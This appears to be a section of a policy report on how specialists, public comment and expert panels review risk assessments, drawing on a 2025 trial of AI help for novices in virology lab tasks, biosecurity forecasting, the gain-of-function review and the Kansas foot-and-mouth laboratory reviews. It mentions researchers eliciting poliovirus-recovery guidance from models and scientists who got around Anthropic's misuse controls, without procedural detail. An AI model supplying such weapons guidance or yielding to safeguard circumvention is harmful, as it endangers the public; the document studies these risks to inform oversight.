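Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest such trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most of the team work at Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

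The tasks used harmless materials to imitate the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that does not cause disease. Participants got a goal and an equipped laboratory, but no protocol and no help from staff. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

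AI may still have helped them. So few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with success rates this low would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The people with AI did better on some other measures. They succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance), and a larger share of them got through 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. In an unplanned analysis of all five tasks together, the team estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. A modest benefit from mid-2025 models is therefore quite likely, but a very large one is not. The team warns against treating its result as a worst case, and the models are now more than a year old.

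Specialists had several jobs in the trial. Ten advisers, including experts in virology, biosecurity and national security, commented on the design, considered whether publishing would be dangerous, and authorised publication. Two represented funders. A committee of three decided who had attended enough sessions to count in a secondary analysis, without knowing which group anyone was in. Staff measured the two groups' samples mixed together, without knowing whose they were. After the trial, the team judged that it had given participants too little DNA to reach the pass mark for producing the virus, and cut the mark to a fifth of the original. It did this before learning who was in which group, so the change is unlikely to have favoured either.

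The most serious misjudgement came before the trial began and left it with too few participants. Based on pilot work, the team expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and it recruited enough people to detect a difference of that size. The experts it consulted had also led it to underestimate how hard the tasks would be for beginners.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

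Tacit knowledge is skill that people cannot write down, such as telling by eye whether cells are healthy. Sceptics of AI's danger in biology often argue that if making a virus takes years of practice beside someone experienced, a chatbot can't supply that skill, however much text it was trained on.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that assessments overstate this barrier, which creates a false sense of security. They examine the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a working bomb, along with past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses. From these they identify what makes a technical project succeed, and argue that a language model can put those elements into words. They then asked three models from 2024 about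 recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

The bomb-maker is weaker evidence than the conversations. He worked in chemistry, which doesn't require keeping organisms alive, and people who tried something similar and gave up rarely become case studies. The conversations show that the models gave correct instructions, but not that a beginner could follow them.

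*Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a meeting of more than 50 experts at which several participants made the opposing case. They stressed that a plausible answer from an AI model is still far from a reliable result in a laboratory. Biological data are patchy, the same experiment can give different results in different places, and the user still needs equipment, materials and practical skill. The Federation nevertheless warns policymakers against overconfidence in either direction, since today's obstacles may not last.

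Hong's trial partly supports both sides. About 95% of the people with AI failed to finish, even with the correct materials available, which supports the sceptics. But more than half the people without AI managed to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard for beginners because it depends on tacit skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so a video can apparently teach some of what a written protocol can't. Assembling DNA went badly for a different reason. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. A better model can correct these factual errors without the user becoming more skilful.

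"Tacit" also covers knowledge that experts could write down but seldom do. SecureBio designed its virology test to capture what researchers pass on in laboratory meetings, and models now outscore the experts on it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that people with limited training and an AI model can perform at or above expert level on computer-based tasks. The remaining barrier is mostly physical skill, and nobody has yet measured how far persistence can make up for a lack of it. Hong's participants had at most 156 hours each and no particular reason to care about the result beyond their pay, while Brent and McKelvey worry about someone who would keep going for a year. We would learn much more from a longer trial with current models, including some participants who already have laboratory experience, than from further argument about the 2025 results.

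### Forecasting

No test directly measures the chance of an epidemic, so specialists have to turn test results into probabilities. They get a precise question and a summary of the evidence, and return a number. Other fields do this too. For example, the assessors of a high-security laboratory in Boston used expert opinion where they had no data. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop on risk modelling thought subject experts gave the most valid estimates but were scarce. The participants considered two partial substitutes: AI models that simulate experts, and superforecasters, who are generalists with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments.

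For the Forecasting Research Institute, Williams and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI model matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test by early 2026. Most participants thought no model would do this until after 2030, but o3 had done it by April 2025.

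The experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at only 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The institute found its experts in leading biology laboratories, an engineering biology consortium, think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity. People who go to such workshops are probably more worried than the average biologist.

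Researchers can rarely check forecasts of a catastrophe, but the Active Site trial let experts make predictions that could be checked within months. Before the results came out, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many people would finish the three core tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the medians.

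| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the least accurate estimates. They may have forgotten how hard it was to learn. There were only 17 virologists, so their estimates are noisy, but Parry and colleagues consider the ranking of the three groups robust because it held in more than three-quarters of random resamples of the answers. They draw no firm conclusion from a single result, but it is evidence against assuming that the person who knows a technique best can also predict how often a beginner will succeed at it.

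After seeing the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The spread of individual estimates matters more than that small shift. In the first round, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher. A company that asked only three of them could get very different estimates depending on which three it chose.

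Experts in the earlier survey said that a model as good as the best virologists would raise the risk fivefold. By the time of the later survey, o3 had met that condition, yet the median estimate was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the later survey had different respondents, who may not have heard about o3, and also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. But it suggests that experts are not very good at predicting how evidence would change their minds, which is a problem for any policy that sets a threshold by asking them.

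### What a small panel can show

Suppose a company asks several experts whether its model is dangerous, and none of them sees a problem. How reassuring that is depends on how many it asked. Let p be the share of all such experts who would see a danger. A randomly chosen expert misses it with probability 1 − p, so n independent experts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the value at which all n would miss it only 5% of the time.

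| Experts asked, none of whom saw a danger | Share of experts who might still see one |
|---|---|
| 3 | up to 63% |
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 16 | up to 17% |
| 46 | up to 6% |

Three chemists rated Mythos 5.1. Even if all three had found the model harmless, most similar chemists could still have disagreed. A company would need 59 experts, all of whom found the model harmless, to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such experts would disagree.

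A danger can also be real even if very few experts recognise it. If one in twenty experts knows the relevant technique, about 60% of randomly chosen ten-person panels will include no one who knows it. Companies should therefore investigate a single well-argued warning rather than average it with the views of nine experts who noticed nothing.

The formula assumes that the company draws experts at random and that they judge independently. Real panels consist of people the organisers know who have the time and are willing to sign a confidentiality agreement. They trained in the same laboratories and read the same papers. If ten experts come from three research groups, and everyone in a group thinks alike, the panel gives no more information than three independent experts, and the bound goes back up to 63%. An expert with a few hours and an early version of a model also doesn't have a fair chance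 of seeing everything.

The field is small, and some specialists contribute to several of its publications. Luca Righetti is a senior author of the Active Site trial, the second author of the forecasting study, and one of the three people who scored company reports against STREAM. Seth Donoughe, SecureBio's director of AI, co-wrote the forecasting study and helped with the trial. Nothing suggests that either did poor work. But because the teams overlap, the three publications are not independent opinions, and they could all share a mistaken assumption.

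Choosing experts deliberately can do better than the formula. A company that is worried about one technique can find the few people who know it well, and if they raise no concerns, that is stronger evidence than if ten random virologists raise none. The company can't choose specialists this way for a danger nobody has thought of, so a panel should also include people from outside the usual circle. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 asked for more experts, but these would add little if they were all colleagues of the first ones.

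### Reading drafts

Specialists who read a draft can catch a wrong claim before it spreads. They usually return comments, and their main limitation is that they see only what the writer included.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, has made such reading routine. It began with two working groups that met in the autumn of 2024, with more than 50 experts in total from AI companies, universities and biosecurity organisations. One discussed AI tools that design biological systems, and the other how to spot and evaluate new risks. Teran, in *NTI bio Advances International Dialogue on AI Biosecurity*, lists fairly general results, and neither group judged a particular model. The first group wanted standard records of how people use design tools, which could help DNA suppliers judge suspicious orders. The second wanted common methods for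 testing models, including third-party tests.

Both groups still exist, as part of NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum*, whose members include people from Google DeepMind, a DNA manufacturer and research institutions in Africa and Asia. The group on new risks now comments on drafts of a survey of the field that NTI publishes every six months. About 10 to 20 other experts contribute to each edition, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scans*, and NTI invites both new and earlier contributors. Returning contributors can see what has changed since the last edition, but they may also miss the same things again.

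Two outsiders read Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* before it was published in September 2026: Andrew Weber, formerly in charge of nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon, and Susan Monarez, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The report covers misuse of Anthropic's models from spying to dating fraud, but the biological cases are the hardest to interpret. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes five of them, including work on bird flu and a grant application for experiments to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. The users were working scientists who had got around Anthropic's controls, and the company could not tell whether they meant harm.

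Biosecurity experts can help a good deal because they know which experiments a legitimate laboratory would have reason to do and which details would be dangerous to publish. But they would need to see the conversations themselves, not just a draft, to check how Anthropic picked the five cases or whether it was right about the roughly 35 worrying research projects it found in a 30-day period. Advisers to the Active Site trial had a stronger position than most readers of drafts because the team sought their authorisation before publishing.

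### Whether biosafety officers take part

A biosafety officer inspects laboratories, trains the people who work in them and investigates accidents. Many research institutions also have a biosafety committee, which reviews risky experiments before they start.

No practising biosafety officer appears to have been publicly acknowledged as contributing to an AI developer's assessment of a model. The closest example is the Active Site trial, whose team thanked a two-person biosafety committee. Such a committee usually makes sure that laboratory work is safe for the people doing it, rather than assessing whether the AI is safe. Industry documents can mislead because they may use "biosafety" in a different sense. The Frontier Model Forum, a body that leading AI companies set up to work on safety, says it aims to advance "the biosafety of leading AI models and systems" (Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio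 Workstream*), where the word has little to do with containment. The Forum says it consulted the biosafety community for a paper on safeguards, but that paper is about deliberate misuse.

Biosafety bodies have not taken on AI assessment either. A review of South Africa, Kenya, Ghana, Uganda and Ethiopia found that none of their national committees is explicitly required to assess the AI models that biologists use. *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence* attributes this to the fact that most of the committees were set up before AI spread into biology. When biosafety committees do discuss AI, they may be discussing its use as a writing aid. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* gives the example of a novice who uses AI to draft an application to modify a microbe but lacks the experience to judge whether the result would be dangerous.

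That novice means no harm and so falls outside both of Anthropic's biological thresholds, which concern weapons. The forecasters' outbreak question included accidents, but the institute asked superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, and had no separate group of biosafety specialists. A biosafety officer could read a sample of the laboratory plans that models write for ordinary researchers and look for mistakes that would expose the person following them.

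## Public comment on drafts

Public comment is open to anyone, whereas specialists usually contribute to an assessment because a company or research team asks them to. The organisers publish a draft, set a deadline and read the comments they receive. Whether they have to respond depends on the kind of document.

### Notice-and-comment in US law

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires US federal agencies to use a procedure called notice-and-comment for most binding regulations. The agency publishes a draft rule in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, and explains its legal authority and reasoning. It opens a docket, a public file where people can read the supporting studies and add comments before a deadline, usually 30 to 60 days away. Officials read the comments, decide what to change, and publish the final rule with a response to the main objections. If the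 final rule differs so much from the draft that readers could not have anticipated it, a court may make the agency start again.

The agency has to answer only significant comments, which roughly means those that would be a reason to change the rule if they were correct. People whom the rule harms can sue, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored such a comment. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended a plan to reduce smog that drifts across state lines. Commenters had asked whether the plan would still make sense if some states dropped out, and five of the nine justices thought the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to give a reasoned answer. Commenters have a reason to be specific, because a detailed objection in the docket can later support a lawsuit.

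The Administrative Procedure Act exempts guidance and general statements of policy from its public comment requirement. Agencies often ask for comments on these anyway, but they don't have to reply, and a commenter they ignore usually has no case in court. A company that invited comments on its capability thresholds would be just as free to ignore the comments.

### Whose comments change rules

Marissa Golden's *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998) examined 11 rules from three federal agencies. Businesses wrote most of the comments on environmental and road-safety rules, but Golden found no consistent bias towards them. The agencies seldom changed a rule much, and when commenters disagreed, officials tended to listen to those who supported the draft.

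*A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, covered more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Businesses wrote 57% of the comments and public interest groups wrote 6%. Final rules tended to move in the direction business commenters wanted, especially when businesses had sent a larger share of the comments. The researchers found no such effect for other groups.

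Outside groups exert much of their influence before a draft is published. In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied 90 US Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic air pollution. Industry sent 81% of the comments, and public interest groups sent 4%. Before the agency published its proposals, industry also had about 170 times as many informal contacts with it as public interest groups did.

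These studies can't show what the agencies would have done without the comments. Businesses may also be more persuasive because they know more about their own factories, which would be a good reason to listen to them. But officials can't always tell who is behind a comment. *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), by Marianne Bertrand and colleagues, found that a nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same rules as a company after the company gave it money. Its comments were also more similar to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were.

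### The gain-of-function review

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of it raises no concern, but a few experiments could make a virus more contagious or more deadly. In 2014, accidents at US laboratories drew attention to these experiments, although none of the accidents involved them. That October, the White House paused federal funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the pause affected 18 projects, seven of which later received exemptions.

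The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to recommend a policy. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds some gain-of-function research, hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits, which it did in *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2024). Notice-and-comment rules did not apply, because the government was preparing funding guidance, not a binding regulation. But the board met in public and accepted written comments at any time. NIH's *Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2016) collects the comments received from October 2014 to June 2016.

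Gryphon had eight months for its assessment, which divided a laboratory accident into three stages: someone catches the virus, the outbreak escapes local control, and it spreads around the world. Laboratories had published so little about human error that Gryphon studied research from nuclear power and chemical engineering, according to NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2015). For most purposes, it estimated how much riskier a modified virus was than a natural one, which didn't require knowing how often accidents happen. It also interviewed 86 people, including virologists, government officials and industry representatives, according to Meyer and Casagrande's *Additional Interview Data* (2016).

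Rocco Casagrande, who led the study, presented the results to the board in January 2016. According to NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2016), the study found that a modified flu virus that spread as easily as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of the people it infected would be riskier than any known natural strain. But it also found that gain-of-function work was, for the time being, the only effective way to develop good enough seasonal flu vaccines.

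### What Klotz found in one chapter

Lynn Klotz, a senior science fellow at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, had less than a month to comment on Gryphon's thousand-page draft before a "soft" deadline of 31 December 2015. Klotz thought it nearly impossible for anyone to follow the whole analysis in that time, and checked only the chapter on accidents.

Gryphon had expressed some of the risk as waiting times. It estimated that if three flu infections had gone unnoticed in 100 laboratories over 20 years, such laboratories might cause a global pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, Klotz (2015) objected that long intervals sound safe because they leave out how many people would die. Klotz instead calculated the expected deaths from one laboratory's work in one year on bird flu adapted to spread through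 the air between mammals.

| Step | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Infections per year in an ordinary flu laboratory | 3 in 2,000 | Gryphon's assumption |
| Reduction for the precautions used with SARS | × 0.03 | Gryphon |
| Chance that an infection leads to a pandemic | × 0.004 | Gryphon |
| Deaths in the pandemic | × about 90 million | Klotz, assuming a quarter of the world is infected and 5% of them die |
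| Expected deaths per laboratory per year | 16.4 | |

The figure of 16 expected deaths a year is an average over very unlikely events. On these figures, a laboratory has about a one in 5.6 million chance each year of starting a pandemic that kills 90 million people. Klotz argued that no ethics board would approve a study of human subjects with that many expected deaths, and wanted a ban on making such viruses.

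The first row is the weakest because Gryphon knew of no infections in those 100 laboratories and assumed that three had happened, which Klotz called a guess. The guess is more reasonable than it looks, because if there were truly no infections in 2,000 laboratory-years, the formula used earlier for expert panels gives a 95% upper bound of almost exactly three in 2,000. But this only works if laboratories notice their infections. Klotz pointed out that many flu infections cause no symptoms, and that a worker who did fall ill would probably assume they caught it from someone outside the laboratory.

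Other steps are uncertain too. In slides collected in *Discussion of NSABB Preliminary Findings and Draft Recommendations* (Berns and Kanabrocki, 2016), Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, credited Klotz for a similar calculation but got 54 expected deaths. Nearly all of the difference arises because Lipsitch assumed that stricter precautions cut infections tenfold, while Klotz assumed about thirtyfold. Klotz also thought the chance of an infection leading to a pandemic could be 50 times higher than Gryphon's figure, which would give 820 deaths. The chapter often gave no references for its data, so Klotz could not tell how reliable its numbers were.

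### The critics' charge and Gryphon's replies

Lipsitch told the board that Gryphon had understated the risks and greatly overstated the benefits. Gryphon's accident scenarios assumed that people caught viruses inside high-containment laboratories, but in 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had mistakenly sent dangerous samples to other laboratories. Lipsitch also estimated that Gryphon's infection rates were 10 to 1,000 times lower than recent data suggested. On benefits, more than 80% of the people Gryphon had consulted either did research on potential pandemic viruses or funded it. Tom Inglesby, of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center's health security centre, agreed that Gryphon's assessment of the benefits mostly reflected the views of the research's supporters.

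Casagrande replied that reports of laboratory accidents often confuse incidents with infections, and that many of the alarming incidents had infected nobody. He also warned that the estimates of absolute risk were the weakest part of the study and should not be the basis for policy. That warning also applies to Klotz's figure of 16.4, which uses the same estimates. But it leaves the board without an answer to Klotz's main question, because a comparison with natural viruses can't show whether either risk is acceptable.

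Gryphon's answer about the interviews was less convincing, because it explained why the sample was lopsided but did not correct it. Corey Meyer, who worked on the benefits, said that everyone they interviewed used alternative methods as well as gain-of-function research. Gryphon had also asked to interview researchers who used only the alternatives, but few had responded.

Others thought Gryphon had made the research look more dangerous than it was. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who did some of the disputed experiments, complained that Gryphon had ignored the extra precautions in laboratories like his. Kanta Subbarao, an influenza researcher at NIH, thought it had exaggerated how vulnerable people still were to the 1918 flu virus, Gryphon's main standard of comparison.

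Subbarao's objection led Gryphon to change its analysis. According to the National Academies' *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), Subbarao gave Gryphon evidence that people exposed to the 2009 flu had a good deal of protection against the 1918 virus. Gryphon recalculated and found that the natural strain from the 1957 pandemic would now cause about 100 times as many cases as the 1918 virus. The 1957 strain is only a tenth as deadly, so it would kill roughly ten times as many people. Gryphon made it the new standard.

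Several critics had a different objection to the 1918 virus. They thought a virus that could start a pandemic was far too dangerous to be a baseline for acceptable risk. They gained little from the change, because Gryphon replaced the 1918 virus with the natural strain that now looked riskiest. Subbarao had offered a fact that Gryphon could check, while these critics were objecting to how much risk society should accept.

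### What changed between the drafts

The board's draft changed more than Gryphon's analysis did. A working group had finished the first version on 23 December 2015, two weeks before the January meeting. In it, NSABB (2015) counted five public meetings of the full board between October 2014 and January 2016. When the board discussed the draft in January, its chair said the board would make no substantive changes until after a public meeting the National Academies would host in March. Critics therefore had more time than Klotz's deadline suggested. The second version came out on 6 May as NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016).

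| First draft, December 2015 | Criticism | Second draft, May 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra review only for viruses that would be highly contagious, highly virulent, and either resistant to control measures or better at spreading than existing strains | Lipsitch and David Relman, of Stanford University, wanted to drop the last condition | Two conditions: highly virulent, and contagious enough for "wide and uncontrollable spread" |
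| The government has "effective" policies for managing the risks | Lipsitch and Relman disagreed | The government has "several" policies |
| No outside body to check the oversight | Both objected that funders and researchers would be overseeing themselves | An external advisory body should help evaluate the policies |
| No recommendation to cover privately funded work | Inglesby and Beth Willis, of a residents' group in Frederick, Maryland, wanted it covered | The government should consider covering all such research, whoever pays |
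| No recommendation to collect accident data | Inglesby wanted better data | The government should consider a system to collect it |

According to NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016), the working group revised the draft extensively in response to feedback and added the advisory body after the March meeting. The group did not credit particular commenters, so the table shows which changes matched comments but does not prove that the comments caused them. The critics also only partly succeeded in changing the definition, because the word "uncontrollable" kept some of the condition they had wanted to remove.

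The board did not adopt the ban Klotz wanted. It decided that the government could fund even the most worrying experiments after proper review, and it preferred general principles to a list of forbidden studies. Federal departments would still make the funding decisions, and the outside body would only review how the process worked.

It is hard to say how much of this came from open comment. Lipsitch, Relman, Inglesby and Willis were invited panellists, with time to address the board in person. Klotz was not on a panel, but the calculation reached the board on one of Lipsitch's slides. A written comment may have more influence if someone at the meeting takes it up.

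In January 2017 the White House told agencies to set up reviews broadly in line with the board's advice (OSTP, *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms*, 2017). The health department (HHS) adopted its own framework that December, which ended the pause on its research after more than three years.

### Two drafting processes for AI

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the European Union have asked outsiders to comment on drafts about dangerous AI models. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1) is voluntary guidance. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is also voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

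| Draft | Published | Time to comment |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1, first | July 2024 | About six weeks |
| AI 800-1, second | January 2025 | About two months |
| EU code, first | November 2024 | Two weeks |
| EU code, second | December 2024 | Under four weeks, including Christmas |
| EU code, third | March 2025 | Under three weeks |

NIST's second draft gave more detail on chemical, biological and cyber risks and on testing. It also put more weight on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do without it, and included more on models that anyone can download. Supporters of such models had pressed for both changes. NIST had not published a final version by late 2025. By then the government had renamed the AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST that wrote the drafts, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Because the guidance was voluntary, commenters could not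 make NIST finish it.

Nearly 1,000 people and organisations joined the EU process for drafting an AI code of practice when it opened in September 2024, and 13 independent experts led the drafting. They published the final code in July 2025, about two months late. Earlier drafts had listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the most powerful models had to assess, but the third draft moved it to a list of risks to consider. Civil society groups objected. The process had no public docket of comments like those in the US, so outsiders can't easily trace such a change to particular commenters.

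Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that model developers had their own workshops with the lead drafters, while most other participants had far less chance to speak. The drafters had reason to meet the companies, which know what is technically feasible and would have to follow the code. But extra meetings give companies the same kind of advantage that Wagner and colleagues found in air-pollution rules. The companies did not get everything they wanted, and Meta refused to sign the final version.

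### Machine-written comments

Fake comments were a problem before language models could write well. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student submitted 7.7 million of them under invented names.

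Many of those comments were easy to spot because they repeated the same text, but language models can word each one differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of all the comments submitted. People who later tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss told the government what he had done and withdrew his comments.

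In a more recent case, southern California's regional air-quality agency proposed rules in 2025 to phase down gas furnaces and water heaters. It received more than 20,000 comments against them, and its board rejected the rules seven to five. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in 2026 that a campaign had generated the comments through CiviClick, a platform that uses AI. When the agency contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, some said they had not written to it. The comments may not have changed the result, since the rules also had genuine opponents.

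In notice-and-comment, a thousand copies of an argument should count no more than one, because the agency has to answer the argument regardless of how many people make it. Mass comments can still do harm by making it harder to find the few that contain new evidence, or by convincing elected officials that the public is angrier than it is. An agency can use software to group similar comments and can check the identities of a sample of commenters. It should be careful about rejecting comments merely because AI helped to write them, since a commenter in Klotz's position could now use a model to check chapters they had no time to read.

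## Appointed expert review panels

Anyone can send in a public comment, but few people have time to check a thousand-page assessment properly. Experts appointed to a review panel spend months judging an assessment, question the people who wrote it, and publish a joint verdict. The US government has used panels to check risk assessments of nuclear reactors and high-security laboratories, so there is a record of what officials did with the verdicts.

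### How a panel works

The National Academies run many of these panels. They are private nonprofit institutions that advise the US government under a charter from Congress, and their operating arm, the National Research Council, ran the laboratory reviews described below.

The sponsor of a study, usually a federal agency, pays for it and works with the Academies' staff to write a statement of task, which sets the questions the panel will answer. According to the Academies' description, which EPA (2016) reprinted, an executive committee must approve the task, work plan and budget, and often changes them. The wording of the task can decide how useful the report will be. A panel asked to judge an assessment may find it worthless but have no authority to say whether the activity being assessed is safe.

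The National Academies, not the sponsor, choose the panel's members, and they publish the proposed names so that outsiders can object. Their rules normally bar anyone with a conflict of interest, such as a virologist whose laboratory would receive money from the project. Believing that such research is worthwhile counts only as a point of view, which the Academies expect members to have and try to balance across the panel. Members speak for themselves, not their employers, and any of them can publish a dissent.

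The panel hears from the sponsor and others in open meetings, sends written questions, and sometimes visits the site. It deliberates in private. Other experts then review its draft, and the panel must respond to their comments before the Academies release the report. The sponsor can't edit the conclusions, and the Academies can't require the sponsor to reply to them.

A panel of this kind usually disbands after it reports. A standing board keeps its members and takes on new questions. It can start faster because its members already know the subject, and they can see whether anyone followed their last advice. But they may grow attached to their earlier positions, and they often depend on the agency they advise for their appointments.

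### The first review of the Kansas laboratory

Foot-and-mouth disease spreads very easily among cattle, pigs and other cloven-hoofed animals. The United States has been free of it since 1929, and since 1937 the government has kept live virus off the mainland. American scientists studied it on Plum Island, off the coast of New York. In January 2009 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) chose Manhattan, Kansas, as the site for a replacement, the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility (NBAF). About a tenth of the country's cattle lived within 200 miles of the site.

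Congress's auditors had already doubted that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had shown the work would be safe on the mainland. So Congress told DHS to assess the risks at the Kansas site and, as the National Research Council recounts, barred it from committing construction money until a panel had reviewed the assessment.

DHS reported in 2010 that the laboratory would bring "extremely low risk" compared with the chance of the virus arriving from somewhere else. The panel rejected this comparison because DHS had never estimated that chance. The panel then combined DHS's own estimates for the different escape routes over the laboratory's expected 50-year life, which DHS had not done. The National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks* gives the result as a nearly 70% chance that escaped virus would cause an infection outside the laboratory, at a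 cost of $9 billion to $50 billion.

If the chance of an outbreak, q, is the same every year, the chance of at least one outbreak in 50 years is 1 − (1 − q)^50. Setting that equal to 0.70 gives q = 1 − 0.30^(1/50), or about 2.4% a year. DHS had split even that yearly risk among separate accidents, each of which looked unlikely.

The panel thought the risk could be considerably higher than DHS had estimated. DHS had ignored the daily washing of animal pens, which would throw far more virus into the air than the accidents it had modelled. It had also ignored the veterinary clinics next door, which were full of sick animals, and the staff who would walk between the buildings. The panel did not believe that officials could find and slaughter 120 to 720 infected herds a day, as DHS had assumed when estimating the damage.

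A panel could not repeat this exercise on most AI risk reports. DHS had published probabilities that a panel could add up, but Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible," and a panel can't calculate the total risk over ten years and thirty models from that rating.

### From 70% to 0.11%

In 2011 Congress again blocked the construction money, this time until DHS finished half of the design and submitted a revised assessment that dealt with the first panel's criticisms. Congress also ordered a second review, due within four months of the revised assessment.

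The second panel started work before DHS had finished its assessment. It held a workshop on DHS's planned methods in September 2011, and in January 2012 it went to Kansas to see the site and hear from the public. Individual members could criticise DHS's plans at these meetings, but under its task the panel could not give collective advice until the assessment was final. DHS delivered three volumes on 10 February 2012 and later answered the panel's questions in writing.

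DHS now put the chance of an accidental release over 50 years at 0.11%. That is about 0.002% a year, or one in 46,000, roughly a thousandth of the 2010 annual figure. A like-for-like comparison would show an even bigger drop, because the 0.11% covered every accidental release, while the 2010 estimate of 70% covered only releases that led to an infection.

The panel accepted that improvements to the building's design, which was by then 65% complete, might explain some of the fall. But it thought that DHS had also artificially lowered the figure by making questionable assumptions. An assessor can do this without making any single assumption that looks absurd, as these invented numbers show.

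| What has to happen in a given year | Realistic chance | Ten times too favourable |
|---|---|---|
| A worker carries virus out of the animal rooms | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Decontamination misses it | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| The virus reaches an animal that can catch it | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| All three | 0.024 (2.4%) | 0.000024 (0.0024%) |

Underestimating three factors tenfold each lowers their product a thousandfold, enough to turn the 2010 figure into the 2012 one. In the National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Conclusions*, the panel found that DHS had called its values conservative when many looked optimistic, and warned that several modest biases in a row can shift a result by many orders of magnitude. The panel did not claim that DHS had made exactly three tenfold errors.

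Multiplying the chances also assumes that the failures are independent. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 100 uses. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail together once in 10,000 uses. But if one tired worker operates both, and a lapse with the first creates a 50% chance of a lapse with the second, both fail once in 200 uses. DHS had treated every event as independent, which the panel thought could seriously understate the total.

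The panel's other main worry was human error, which DHS had named in 2010 as the most likely cause of an escape. In 2012, however, DHS concluded that earthquakes and tornadoes were about 20 times more likely to release the virus than staff mistakes and equipment failures in daily operations. Combined with the one-in-46,000 total, this implies that such mistakes and failures would release the virus about once in a million years. The virus had escaped from a British laboratory only five years earlier. For at least one route, DHS had assumed, with little justification, that its workers would make several times fewer errors than similarly skilled people in similar laboratories.

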